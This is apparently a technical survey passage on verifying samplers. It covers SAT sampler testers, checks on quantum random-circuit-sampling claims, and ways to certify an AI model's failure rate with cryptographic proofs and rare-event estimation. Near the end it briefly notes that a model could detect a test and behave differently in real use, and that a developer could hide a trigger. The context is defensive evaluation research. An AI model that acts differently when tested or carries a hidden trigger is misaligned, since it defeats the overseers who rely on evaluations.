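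These rules don't generally give a uniform distribution. On the three-variable formula above, they produce two of the solutions with probability about 31% each and the other two with probability about 19% each. Golia and colleagues don't claim that CMSGen is uniform on all formulas, and they say current techniques can't determine which formulas it is uniform on.

Barbarik accepted CMSGen on all 50 formulas in the evaluation. CMSGen was also, on average, more than 420 times as fast as UniGen3 on formulas that both could handle. A common goal in software testing is to cover every valid pair of option settings. With 1,000 samples for each of 110 systems, CMSGen covered nearly all such pairs, while STS covered 80% and QuickSampler 52% on average.

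However, this evaluation set η to 1.8, so the guarantee of rejection applied only to samplers at a total variation distance of 0.9 or more from uniform. A sampler uniform over 15% of the solutions would be at distance 0.85, and Barbarik could accept it without violating its guarantee.

Zeyen and colleagues later tested CMSGen and six other samplers without rewriting any formulas. One of their five tests compares how often each variable is true in the samples with how often it is true among all solutions, and another counts repeated solutions. The table shows how many of the five tests each sampler passed on a collection of 195 mostly real-world formulas, though not every test finished on every formula. The Barbarik columns give the number of formulas on which Barbarik accepted the sampler.

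| Sampler | Barbarik, 2019 (η = 0.9) | Barbarik, 2021 (η = 1.8) | Tests passed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen | 101 of 101 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| STS | 0 of 101 | 14 of 50 | 1 of 5 |
| QuickSampler | 0 of 101 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| CMSGen | Not tested | 50 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| SPUR | Trusted sampler | Trusted sampler | 1 of 5 |

In the test for repeats, a uniform sampler would have produced about ten repeats per formula. UniGen3 averaged 10.2 and CMSGen averaged 77,232. A few formulas produced most of CMSGen's repeats, but its median was still 32.

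These results don't prove that Barbarik broke its guarantee, because the formulas were different and η was very large in the 2021 evaluation. CMSGen may also violate the consistency assumption. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since if the assumption held, a sampler far enough from uniform on all 50 formulas would have at most a 10% chance of passing each one. But tuning a sampler against Barbarik favors settings that do well on rewritten formulas, which may not be the best settings for the originals.

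SPUR's failures are surprising because its algorithm provably samples uniformly. If Zeyen and colleagues are right, the problem must be in the program or in how they ran it.

Unlike Barbarik, their tests need no assumption about rewritten formulas, but each checks only one feature of the distribution. Suppose a formula has no constraints, and a sampler returns only the solutions with an even number of true variables, each equally often. Every variable is true half the time, as it should be, so a test of those frequencies would not detect that half of the solutions are missing. Another of the five tests checks whether the number of true variables is even or odd, and it would catch this sampler. A developer could still design a non-uniform sampler that passes all five.

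### Weighted samplers

Many machine learning applications need solutions with unequal probabilities. For example, a formula may describe the observed evidence, and a statistical model may assign each solution a weight. Barbarik2, a program by Meel and colleagues, compares the tested sampler's choices with these weights. If s has three times the weight of t, the sampler should return s 75% of the time on the rewritten formula.

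This takes many samples when the weights are very unequal. If s has a million times the weight of t, t should appear about once in a million runs, so checking the ratio takes millions of runs. The bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the tilt, which is the largest ratio between the weights of two solutions. For one formula with a tilt of 4 × 10¹¹, the bound was 6 × 10²⁷ samples. The number actually used was much lower, because a good sampler rarely returns the lightest solutions, so they rarely appear in a pair. Accepting a sampler typically took around 100,000 samples.

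Meel and colleagues ran Barbarik2 on 72 formulas, with a rejection distance of 0.8. It accepted the weighted version of UniGen on all 35 formulas that this sampler could handle. It rejected the weighted QuickSampler on 68 formulas and accepted it on four. It rejected the weighted STS on 62 formulas and accepted it on seven, and three runs timed out.

Barbarik3, from *On Scalable Testing of Samplers*, removes the dependence on the tilt. It requires an oracle that gives the exact target probability of any solution, and sorts solutions into buckets whose probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. The test has two parts:

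- It checks whether the tested sampler's solutions fall into the buckets in the right proportions.
- It draws solutions from the target and from the tested sampler, and compares pairs that fall in the same bucket. The correct ratio is then never more extreme than two to one.

With n variables, there are slightly more than n buckets. Checking the proportions takes on the order of n/η² draws, where η is now the total variation distance. The second part needs only about √n draws from each source to find suitable pairs, because of the birthday effect. Barbarik3 used at most a tenth as many samples as Barbarik2 on a weighted UniGen3 and at most 1/450 as many on the weighted STS. But Barbarik3 still rewrites formulas to compare pairs, so it relies on a similar consistency assumption.

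### Fixing some of the variables

Subcube conditioning is another way to test a sampler. The tester fixes some of the variables and receives a draw from the distribution restricted to solutions with those values. With a SAT sampler, the tester can add a constraint such as "x is true" to the formula and run the sampler again. This is a more ordinary request than asking the sampler to choose between two arbitrary solutions, but the tester must still assume that the added constraint doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining solutions.

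Subcube conditioning can greatly reduce the number of queries a test needs. According to *Uniformity Testing over Hypergrids with Subcube Conditioning* (2023), testing whether a distribution is uniform over all n-bit strings takes about √n/ε² queries, which is nearly optimal. For n = 60 and ε = 0.1, that is under 1,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the solutions of a formula are usually a small fraction of all n-bit strings, so testing a SAT sampler requires a more general method.

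Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023), in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, give a tolerant test that estimates the distance between any two samplers, P and Q:

1. Draw a solution from Q.
2. Estimate its probability under each sampler, one variable at a time. For the solution "true, false, true", this means estimating how often x is true, then how often y is false when x is true, and then how often z is true given both. The product is the probability of the solution.
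3. If Q gives the solution a higher probability than P does, record 1 − P/Q. Otherwise record 0.
4. Repeat, and take the average of the recorded values as the estimated distance.

For example, suppose P gives four outcomes probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and Q gives each of them 0.25. The recorded values are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. They are equally likely under Q, so their average is 0.2, which is the total variation distance between P and Q.

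The second step takes many queries when a variable rarely has the required value, so Kumar and colleagues alter P slightly to ensure that each value always has a probability of at least order 1/n. The test must accept below distance ε₁ and reject above ε₂. It then needs about n³/(ε₂−ε₁)⁵ queries in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the previous method took about n⁵ and wasn't tolerant. But the constants are so large that, with 100 variables and thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7, the algorithm's stated query limit is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

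*Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) reduces the dependence on n to n² for samplers that repeatedly reduce a problem to a smaller one of the same kind, such as the exact sampler that fixes one variable at a time. If the first few variables already have values, that sampler continues from there, so the consistency assumption follows from how it works. The paper applied its method to programs that choose a random order for tasks when some must come before others. Its analysis doesn't cover other kinds of sampler, and the best known lower bound is only about n/log n.

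If a tester can draw samples conditioned on any set of outcomes, the number of samples it needs may not depend on N, the total number of outcomes. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (2025) cites a method that estimates the distance to a known distribution with about 1/ε⁴ conditional samples, compared with at least order N/log N plain samples. However, Kumar and colleagues say that nobody has a practical way to supply conditional samples for arbitrary sets.

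Even subcube and pairwise queries can be hard to simulate for some sources. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) therefore studies tests that use a weaker query, in which the tester fixes every variable except one and receives a random value for that one.

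## Checking quantum random circuit sampling with cross-entropy benchmarking

Barbarik can test a fast SAT sampler by comparing it with a slow, trusted one. Teams that build quantum computers claim that their device draws samples faster than any classical (non-quantum) computer could, which rules out this kind of comparison.

The usual task is random circuit sampling. The experimenter picks a quantum circuit on n qubits at random, and the device runs it many times, returning a string of n bits each time. The device should return each string x with the ideal probability p(x) predicted by quantum mechanics. The samples are almost useless in themselves. Experimenters chose the task because it is very hard for classical computers and relatively easy for quantum ones.

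### The linear score

*Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* introduced cross entropy as a benchmark for these experiments in 2016. In the linear version that most teams now use, the verifier calculates the ideal probability of each string the device returned, and then computes

score = 2ⁿ × (mean of p(x) over the returned strings) − 1.

If the strings are uniformly random, the mean of p(x) is 1/2ⁿ and the score is 0. An ideal device returns each string x with probability p(x), so the mean is the sum of p(x)² over all strings. The test for uniformity also measures this sum. For two qubits whose four strings have probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the sum is 0.30 and an ideal device scores 4 × 0.30 − 1 = 0.2.

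In large random circuits, the probabilities vary more and follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, in which a fraction e^(−z) of the strings have a probability above z/2ⁿ. About 37% of strings are therefore more likely than average, and about 14% are more than twice as likely as average. The sum of p(x)² is about 2/2ⁿ, so an ideal device scores about 1.

Real devices make errors in most runs. If a device returns an ideal sample with probability F and a uniformly random string otherwise, its score is F. A score of 0.002 therefore corresponds to two ideal samples per thousand runs.

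Detecting such a low score takes many samples. For a uniformly random string, 2ⁿp(x) has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the score from M samples has a standard error of 1/√M. With 250,000 samples, the standard error is 0.002, as large as the score. A million samples put the score two standard errors above zero, and reaching five standard errors takes about six million samples. In general, the verifier needs on the order of 1/F² samples, regardless of the number of qubits.

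### Experiments since 2019

Google's 2019 experiment used Sycamore, a 53-qubit processor. According to *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020), its largest circuits had 20 cycles and 430 two-qubit gates, with a predicted fidelity of 0.2%. The team collected 30 million samples from simplified versions of ten such circuits and reported a score of about 0.0022, more than ten standard errors above zero. Drawing a million samples took about 200 seconds, and the team estimated that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years.

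The table lists this experiment and its main successors, including two by the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and two by the company Quantinuum. The estimates for the older devices come from *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026), which gives only their rough size. The last row comes from *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

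| Experiment | Qubits | Estimated score or fidelity | Classical simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | 0.002 | Done, now within minutes |
| USTC, 2021 | 56 | Around 0.001 | Estimated at a few days on thousands of GPUs |
| Google, 2024 | 67 | Around 0.001 | None known |
| Quantinuum, 2024 | 56 | Around 0.1 | None known |
| USTC, 2025 | 83 | Around 0.001 | None known |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 98 | Around 0.1 | None known |
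| BlueQubit on an IBM device, 2026 | 61 | 0.0023 | Estimated at 110 years on a supercomputer |

Hangleiter gives 70 qubits for Google's 2024 experiment, while Sedrakyan and colleagues give 67.

Quantinuum uses trapped ions instead of superconducting circuits. Its 2024 processor took 80 milliseconds for each layer of two-qubit gates, compared with 20 nanoseconds for Google's, according to *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025). The Quantinuum processor's higher fidelity compensates for its slower gates by reducing the number of samples needed. A score of 0.1 is five standard errors above zero after 2,500 samples.

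The verifier can infer a quantum advantage from a high score only if the score reflects how well the device ran the circuit, no classical method can reach the same score in a comparable time, and the verifier can compute the ideal probabilities.

### Does the score reflect fidelity?

Fidelity measures the overlap between the quantum state the device prepared and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each qubit has an error with probability ε in each layer, the fidelity of a circuit with n qubits and d layers is about e^(−εnd). Hangleiter puts εn between 0.2 and 0.4 for the Google and USTC experiments. With εn = 0.3 and 20 layers, the fidelity is e^(−6), or about 0.0025.

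Gao and colleagues, in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (2021), studied when the score matches the fidelity. Later work found a sharp threshold in εn, whose value depends on the circuit design. Below the threshold, the score and the fidelity fall at the same rate as layers are added. Above it, the score falls more slowly than the fidelity. If the fidelity fell by a factor of e per layer and the score by only √e, a 20-layer circuit would have a score of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ but a fidelity of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

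A classical program can exploit this difference. For example, it can delete the gates that connect the two halves of a 53-qubit circuit. Each half has at most 27 qubits, which an ordinary computer can simulate, and samples from the separate halves still agree slightly with the full circuit. Sedrakyan and colleagues calculate that such samples with a score of 0.0023 would have a fidelity of only about one in a million.

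Hangleiter reports that Google's first experiment was at the threshold and the later ones were well below it. This analysis assumes that errors are local and barely depend on the circuit, and the teams tested those assumptions on individual gates and larger circuits. If the errors are not of this kind, the score can differ from the fidelity. For example, Hangleiter describes a state with a fidelity of about 0.79 that produces uniformly random strings, which score 0.

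### Could a classical computer reach the score?

*On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2019) bases the second premise on a conjecture about estimating the probability that a random circuit outputs all zeros. The conjecture is that no efficient classical algorithm has even a slightly smaller mean squared error than the trivial estimate of 1/2ⁿ.

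They showed that a program that could efficiently fake a high score would refute this conjecture:

1. Add NOT gates to a random selection of the circuit's outputs, so that a random string z takes the place of the all-zeros string.
2. Run the program on the modified circuit.
3. If it returns z, guess slightly more than 1/2ⁿ. Otherwise guess 1/2ⁿ.

The guess is slightly better than the trivial one because the program returns strings with above-average probabilities and can't tell which string is z. But the program almost never returns z, so the improvement is exponentially small. The conjecture is a very strong assumption because it has to rule out even an improvement this small.

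It has also been disproved for circuits whose depth grows more slowly than the number of qubits, as Tanggara, Gu and Bharti note in *Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking for Sublinear-Depth Circuit* (2024). In *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits* (2020), Barak, Chou and Gao gave the first algorithm designed specifically to get a high score, but it didn't work for circuits like Google's.

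Later algorithms of this type run in polynomial time, and their score falls as e^(−κd), with κ between 0.4 and 0.5 for the Google and USTC designs. With κ = 0.45 and 20 layers, that is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 for a device with εn = 0.3. The devices therefore score higher, but nobody has proved a lower limit on κ. Hangleiter considers it an open question whether better algorithms could match the current devices.

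Simulating the circuit itself is slower but more faithful. Google's 10,000-year estimate assumed one particular algorithm. Another team soon estimated that a supercomputer could do the simulation in two and a half days. In 2022, Pan, Chen and Zhang produced a million independent samples with a fidelity of about 0.0037 in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. A later group used 1,432 GPUs to produce better samples than Sycamore's in less time than the experiment took.

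The device's low fidelity makes these simulations easier. A simulation that adds up only 0.2% of the paths through the circuit, in suitably chosen groups, reaches a fidelity of about 0.2% with about 0.2% of the work.

The estimate of 110 years for the 61-qubit experiment rests on the same principle. Sedrakyan and colleagues calculate that one exact amplitude takes nearly 10²² complex operations. They assume that a simulator needs ten amplitudes per sample and can reduce the work in proportion to the fidelity. A million samples would then take 1.2 × 10²⁷ machine operations on Frontier, a US supercomputer, while the quantum device took 19 seconds.

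This estimate is for the best method they found, so a better one could lower it. They report that short searches for a simulation strategy overestimated the computation needed to simulate earlier experiments by factors of 100 to 100,000. They searched for longer, but leave open whether approximate methods, or methods that compute many amplitudes together, would be faster. The only random circuit sampling experiment that Hangleiter knew had been simulated was Google's first.

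In 2023, Aharonov, Gao, Landau, Liu and Vazirani showed that a classical computer can sample from noisy random circuits in polynomial time if the error rate per gate stays fixed as the circuits grow. Noise strongly suppresses the contributions that involve many qubits, so the algorithm can ignore them. But the exponent in its running time rises as the error rate falls, so the algorithm is impractical for current devices.

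Hangleiter replies that error rates have not stayed fixed. At an error rate of 0.5%, a 53-qubit circuit with 20 layers has a fidelity of about 0.005, but a 200-qubit circuit with 30 layers has a fidelity of about 10⁻¹³, which no experiment could detect. To keep the fidelity measurable, engineers must reduce the error rate roughly in proportion to 1/n, and so far they have.

### Can the verifier compute the ideal probabilities?

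The verifier can't benefit from the device's low fidelity, because scoring samples requires accurate ideal probabilities. For the 61-qubit circuit, computing one probability takes about two days on the entire Frontier supercomputer. Scoring a million samples would take about 5,000 years, compared with 110 years to fake them. A prover could certify a single probability with the sumcheck protocol, but the prover would have to do an exponential amount of work.

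Experimenters therefore estimate the score indirectly. Sedrakyan and colleagues used two methods:

- They removed the gates between three or four patches of the chip, simulated each patch classically, and multiplied the patches' scores.
- They ran a circuit forwards and then backwards, and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting values. This needs no simulation.

The two methods agreed at every depth from 20 to 40 cycles. Other teams extrapolated from smaller circuits. Researchers have since computed the score of Google's 2019 experiment directly, and it matched the earlier estimate within the error bars.

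Hangleiter argues that this evidence meets the usual standard of experimental physics, because different extrapolations would be unlikely to agree by coincidence. He compares it to the first tests of Bell's inequality in the 1980s, which convinced most physicists although some loopholes remained. When he informally polled researchers in the field, fewer than half believed that anyone had achieved a quantum advantage.

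Agreement between extrapolations gives no soundness against a dishonest prover. The prover can see which circuits have separate patches, run or simulate those correctly, and return random strings for the full circuit. The verifier can't detect this because it can't compute the full circuit's cross-entropy score.

### Why samples can't certify the whole distribution

Even if the verifier could compute every ideal probability, the score would measure only one feature of the device's distribution. A device that always returned the same string, one whose ideal probability is 2/2ⁿ, would score 1. The verifier could easily notice the repeats, but it would be much harder to detect a device that excluded a random half of all strings and returned the others in the right proportions. That device would also score about 1, although its distribution would be at distance 0.5 from the ideal one.

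The verifier can detect this device from its samples only by looking for repeated strings, as in the test for uniformity. Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018), in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, proved that certifying closeness to the ideal distribution takes at least order 2^(n/4)/ε² samples for random circuits. This holds even if the verifier knows all the ideal probabilities and has unlimited computing power.

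For 53 qubits, 2^(n/4) is about 10,000. The bound is low because the proof uses only the average squared probability, which would allow one string to have a probability as high as about 1/√N, where N = 2ⁿ. If the probabilities follow the Porter–Thomas pattern, the theorem of Valiant and Valiant that underlies the proof gives a bound of order √N/ε² samples. Ignoring constants and the factor of 1/ε², that is about 95 million samples for 53 qubits and 10¹⁵ for 100.

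Hangleiter and colleagues point out that the difficulty comes from the flatness of the distribution, not from quantum mechanics. Flatness is also central to the usual arguments that random circuits are hard to simulate, so the same property that supports the claim of quantum advantage prevents an efficient check. By the simulation argument, a prover can't reduce the number of samples needed either.

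### Certified randomness with a deadline

A verifier can avoid some of these problems by using circuits that it can simulate slowly, and requiring fast answers. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, used this approach to obtain random bits from a server they didn't have to trust:

1. The client generated new 56-qubit circuits and sent them to a Quantinuum computer over the internet, asking for one string from each.
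2. It required an average response time of at most 2.2 seconds. The actual average was 2.154 seconds.
3. After collecting 30,010 strings, it picked 1,522 at random and computed their ideal probabilities on supercomputers.
4. It accepted because the score was 0.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that it had set in advance.

Simulating one of these circuits takes about 100 seconds using all of Frontier, so a dishonest server with four times Frontier's power could reach only about 9% fidelity in 2.2 seconds. To pass, it would have to take some of its strings from a real quantum computer, and those strings are unpredictable.

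The client also had to allow for the chance that the server scored well by luck on the 1,522 strings the client checked. With a soundness error of one in a million, it could conclude that at least 1,297 of the 30,010 strings came from a quantum computer. This guarantees 71,313 bits of entropy, about 4% of the bits it received. The guarantee would fall to almost zero against a server with six times Frontier's power. Completeness was also weak, because an honest server would fail about half the time with these thresholds.

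The guarantee rests on an unproven argument, which assumes that the server either runs a circuit on a quantum computer or simulates it with the best known methods, and that no classical shortcut to a high score exists. Liu and colleagues note that a faster exact simulation would help the client as much as the server. A faster approximate simulation, however, could help the server more.

### Peaked circuits

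The verifier doesn't need a supercomputer if the circuit has a hidden answer. In *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling*, Aaronson and Zhang (2024) proposed peaked circuits, which look random but return one particular string far more often than any other. The verifier knows this string and checks whether the server returns it. If each run returns the string with probability 1%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 runs is above 99%. A server that can only guess has to pick it from the 2ⁿ possible outputs of an n-qubit circuit.

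Aaronson and Zhang started with layers of random gates, then added layers optimized to create the peak. They left open how to generate peaked circuits efficiently and whether a classical computer can distinguish them from fully random ones. *Complexity and hardness of random peaked circuits* (2025) notes that numerical optimization alone can't produce circuits that classical computers can't simulate, and proposes joining smaller ones together.

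Hiding the peak has proved difficult. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025) presented a method for building large peaked circuits and claimed a quantum advantage based on the running times of known simulators. In April 2026, *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* described a classical simulation of these circuits and attributed the weakness to the overly regular way they create their peak. Shepherd and Bremner's earlier scheme, which used another type of circuit, also failed because a classical algorithm could extract its secret.

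Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues (2026) give the idea a cryptographic basis in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation*. They assume that quantum circuits can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits the rewritten version came from. They also need a slightly stronger assumption than that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that classical computers can't. Under these assumptions, their protocol needs only two messages, and anyone can check the answer. However, they offer only a proposed approach to obfuscating circuits in this way.

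### Error checks inside the circuit

In IBM's approach, by contrast, the verifier trusts the experimenter and wants to know whether noise has ruined the computation. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) start with a Clifford circuit, which classical computers can simulate efficiently. Their main example has 64 qubits, plus 12 that detect errors.

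1. The experimenter runs the Clifford circuit, discards every run in which a check detects an error, and measures the fidelity of the rest. It was 0.38.
2. The experimenter adds 314 T gates, which make the circuit much harder to simulate, only at places where they don't affect the checks.
3. Some errors that were harmless before may now do damage. Martiel and colleagues estimate that this reduces the fidelity by at most about 0.01.
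4. After allowing for statistical error, they conclude with 95% confidence that the fidelity is at least 0.349.

These checks don't require simulating the hard circuit, and they allow stronger and more correlated noise than the cross-entropy score does. But they assume that the T gates add no noise of their own and that the same noise affects both circuits. A dishonest operator could also make up data that pass the checks.

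On July 30, 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a quantum advantage with a 70-qubit version of these circuits, whose qubits formed a line. Other researchers soon computed the probabilities of all its samples, and the team switched to the 64-qubit version, whose qubits form a ring. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) concluded that simulating the new circuit with its method would be impractical.

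In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) sampled a graph-state quantum advantage experiment on eight GPUs, as described in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. They produced 1,389 samples in 864 seconds, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. The quantum device took 870 seconds to produce the same number. They also drew exact samples from an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates. Half of that circuit's output bits are independent fair coin flips, so the program can pick them at random and then compute the other half from a much smaller quantum state.

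Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness of the 64-qubit circuit to its error checks. Good checks cover nearly all of the early part of the circuit, leaving few places there for T gates. Only one of the 314 T gates is in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit classically. Qiu and colleagues also found counterexamples to the idea that better checks always make a circuit easier to simulate, so a different design might avoid the problem.

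### Cryptographic tests of a quantum computer

Other protocols use established cryptography to protect a classical verifier from a dishonest server. The verifier holds a trapdoor, a secret that makes a function easy to invert, and the server must answer questions that a classical computer could answer only by breaking the cryptography. Hangleiter says these tests need about as many qubits and operations as factoring large numbers, which is far beyond current devices. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) proposes a trapdoor test with much shallower circuits.

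A test of this kind usually shows only that the server has a quantum computer. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (2026) gives an interactive protocol for the sampling task itself, for every distribution that a quantum computer can sample efficiently. The lower bound on samples doesn't apply because it assumes the verifier receives finished samples from an unknown source, while here the verifier's messages control how the server produces them. The guarantee is also weaker than closeness in total variation distance, since it says only that an efficient quantum algorithm can distinguish the verified samples from ideal ones with at most a small advantage.

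## Certifying a failure rate when the model itself can be inspected

An AI model is a program, so its developer can commit to it by publishing a cryptographic hash of its weights. Suppose a public program turns n random bits into an input, and another program decides whether the model's answer is a failure. If the model picks its words at random, the n bits can also supply that randomness. Together, the three programs form one circuit that outputs 1 for a failure. The failure rate is then exactly the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible bit strings for which the circuit outputs 1.

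The earlier proof that a prover can't reduce the number of runs assumed a verifier who could only draw random runs. The proof doesn't cover parties who can work with the circuit, so a protocol for counting or for set sizes might need fewer runs.

### Counting the failing inputs

The following costs are derivations from the protocols' general guarantees, not published results about AI models.

The sumcheck protocol gives an exact count and would catch a prover who left out even one failing input, but the honest prover has to add up 2ⁿ terms. A prompt of 30 tokens, chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,000, takes about 467 random bits, so the sum has roughly 10¹⁴⁰ terms. If the generator uses only 30 bits, there are about a billion possible prompts, and the developer can run the model on all of them and prove the total. That takes about 360 times as many runs as a clean sample of three million,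 and the exact result applies only to those billion prompts.

The lower-bound protocol for set sizes could show that nearly every string passes, but it can only distinguish sizes that differ by a factor of two, and 2ⁿ and (1−ε)·2ⁿ are almost equal. The parties would therefore have to count lists of t passing strings. A failure rate of ε multiplies the number of such lists by (1−ε)ᵗ, which reaches 1/2 when t is about 0.7/ε. For a rate of one in a million, each list contains about 693,000 strings, and the verifier has to run the model on all of them to confirm that they pass. If the verifier requires 63 successful challenges, as in the earlier example, it runs the model about 44 million times, compared with three million for plain sampling.

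The upper-bound protocol could show that few strings fail, but for each round the verifier needs a random failing string that the prover doesn't know. It can find one only by running the model on random inputs until it fails, which takes about 1/ε runs. At a failure rate of one in a million, 60 rounds take about 60 million runs. By then the verifier has seen 60 failures and can estimate the rate to within about 25% from its own runs, so the protocol adds nothing. If the model never fails, the verifier can't begin the protocol because it has no failing string.

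Proving that a failure rate is high is much easier than proving that it is low. A critic who finds a phrase that makes the model fail can name it, and the verifier can then run the model on 30 random prompts that contain it. If all 30 fail, the verifier can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such prompts do. If the phrase appears in one prompt in a billion, those 30 runs are enough to establish, with the same confidence, an overall failure rate of at least 0.9 in a billion. The developer has no comparable way to show that no other phrase has the same effect.

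### Proving that an evaluation took place

The developer can instead prove that it correctly reported the results of a set of random tests. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such proofs for several types of model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short cryptographic proof that a computation on secret data gave a stated output. Here it shows that a model whose weights have the published hash gives output y on input x, without revealing the weights. The guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

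A developer who chooses the tests can choose ones that the model passes. Public randomness removes that choice:

1. The developer publishes the hash of the weights, the input generator, the grading program and the number of runs.
2. A public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw, produces a seed that determines every input and every random choice the model makes.
3. The developer runs the tests and publishes the number of failures, with a proof.
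4. Anyone can check the proof and calculate a bound on the failure rate.

The developer must commit to the model before learning the seed, because otherwise it could train the model on those inputs. A developer could also commit to many models and report only those that pass. If 20 bad models each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The verifier therefore needs a public record of every commitment.

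The bound is still 3 divided by the number of clean runs, but now the developer does the runs. South and colleagues describe an additional proof that reveals only the total, so the developer can also keep the individual answers private. The proof doesn't prevent the model from detecting a test and behaving differently in real use.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proving takes. The table gives South and colleagues' 2024 measurements and the machine time that 30 million runs would take at the same speed. If none of those runs showed a failure, they would support a bound of one in ten million on the failure rate.

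| Model | Parameters | Proving one run | Verifying one run | Proving key | Proving 30 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB | 3 years |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB | 33 years |
| Image decoder | 1.1 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB | 135 years |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB | 2,640 years |

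For the language model, one run produces one token, so answers of 200 tokens would take 200 times as long. The proofs can run in parallel, but each machine needs enough memory for the proving key. Checking 30 million separate proofs would take about 2.6 years, and the proofs would occupy 21 terabytes. The developer can combine them into one proof with extra work. For a model this small, checking a proof takes much longer than running the model, so the proofs are useful for keeping the weights secret but don't save the verifier any work.

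These figures describe one general-purpose toolkit in 2024, which South and colleagues themselves called extremely slow, and they aren't a guide to current speeds. The total time falls in proportion to the time per run. At one second per run, 30 million runs would take a single machine about a year.

Spot checks don't work for rare failures, though they would require fewer proofs. Suppose the developer publishes three million results and then proves 300 that the verifier picks at random. If the developer has hidden three failures, the chance that the verifier picks any of them is 0.03%. To certify that no run failed, the developer has to prove every run.

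A smaller technical problem is that the proof applies to a version of the model with rounded arithmetic. This version may occasionally give a different answer from the model in use, which could matter when the claim is about a failure rate of one in a million.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have also tried to estimate very low failure rates with far fewer runs than sampling requires. Their methods show how much information a model's internals can add, but they give no guarantee against a dishonest developer.

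Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied language models of one, two and four layers. They defined a "failure" as the model's top choice being a particular token, and selected tokens for which this happens on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find any failures. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities.

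Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause a failure and then corrects for the bias. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains a certain word, and the estimator draws such inputs half the time. Each failure on such an input counts as 0.00002 instead of 1. If 200 of 1,000 draws contain the word and cause a failure, the estimated failure rate from these inputs is 200 × 0.00002/1,000, or four in a million. Wu and Hilton chose which inputs to favor using the model's gradients, which show how changing each token affects the output.

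Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can estimate the failure rate without finding a failing input. It records the model's final internal activations on about 65,000 inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate is reliable if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Even with many more samples, this method did worse than importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

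For the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the better importance-sampling method, 2.16 for the decomposition, and 2.62 for always guessing the best constant. An estimate has a loss of 1.48 if it is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 if it is 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high. So both methods did better than a constant guess, but neither gave precise probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that these scores also depend on a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

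Importance sampling can give a valid lower bound on the failure rate. If the verifier draws the samples itself and knows the exact correction for each, the estimate is never negative, and its average is at most the true rate. By Markov's inequality, it then exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence, even if someone else chose which inputs to favor. There is no matching upper bound, because the samples may not include the inputs that cause most of the failures.

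Wu and Hilton give an example in which this search can't succeed. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, although the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A developer could hide a trigger in the same way.

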